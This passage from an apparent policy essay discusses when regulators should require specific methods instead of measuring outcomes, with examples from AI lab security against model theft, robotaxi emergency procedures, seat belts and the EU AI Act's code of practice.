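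### When to name the method

Some results cannot be measured even with a large fleet. A laboratory that has never had a model stolen, as far as it knows, may have excellent security, may not yet have attracted a capable thief, or may have missed a theft. A test of results cannot tell these apart. A rule that named specific protections, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of a model's parameters, would be easier to check.

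Requiring a specific method also makes sense when people outside the company have to use the product. While a city has one or two robotaxi fleets, each company can choose how firefighters move a stopped car. With six fleets, crews would have to remember six procedures in an emergency, so it would be safer to require the same release in the same place on every vehicle.

Prescribing a method does less harm when every path can adopt it cheaply. A seat belt works the same way whether a person or software is driving, and Zoox can fit one as easily as Jaguar can. Adding a brake pedal to a vehicle designed without a driver's seat costs more than the parts, because the maker has to redesign the cabin around the pedal.

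Regulators can also name a method without making it compulsory. Under the AI Act, developers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. A developer that declines to sign the code, as Meta did, has to show that its own methods are adequate. The code gives small firms clear instructions, and firms with unusual designs can use another method if officials are willing to accept good alternatives. To check that they are, the regulator could publish how many firms asked to use another method, how long each waited and how many succeeded.
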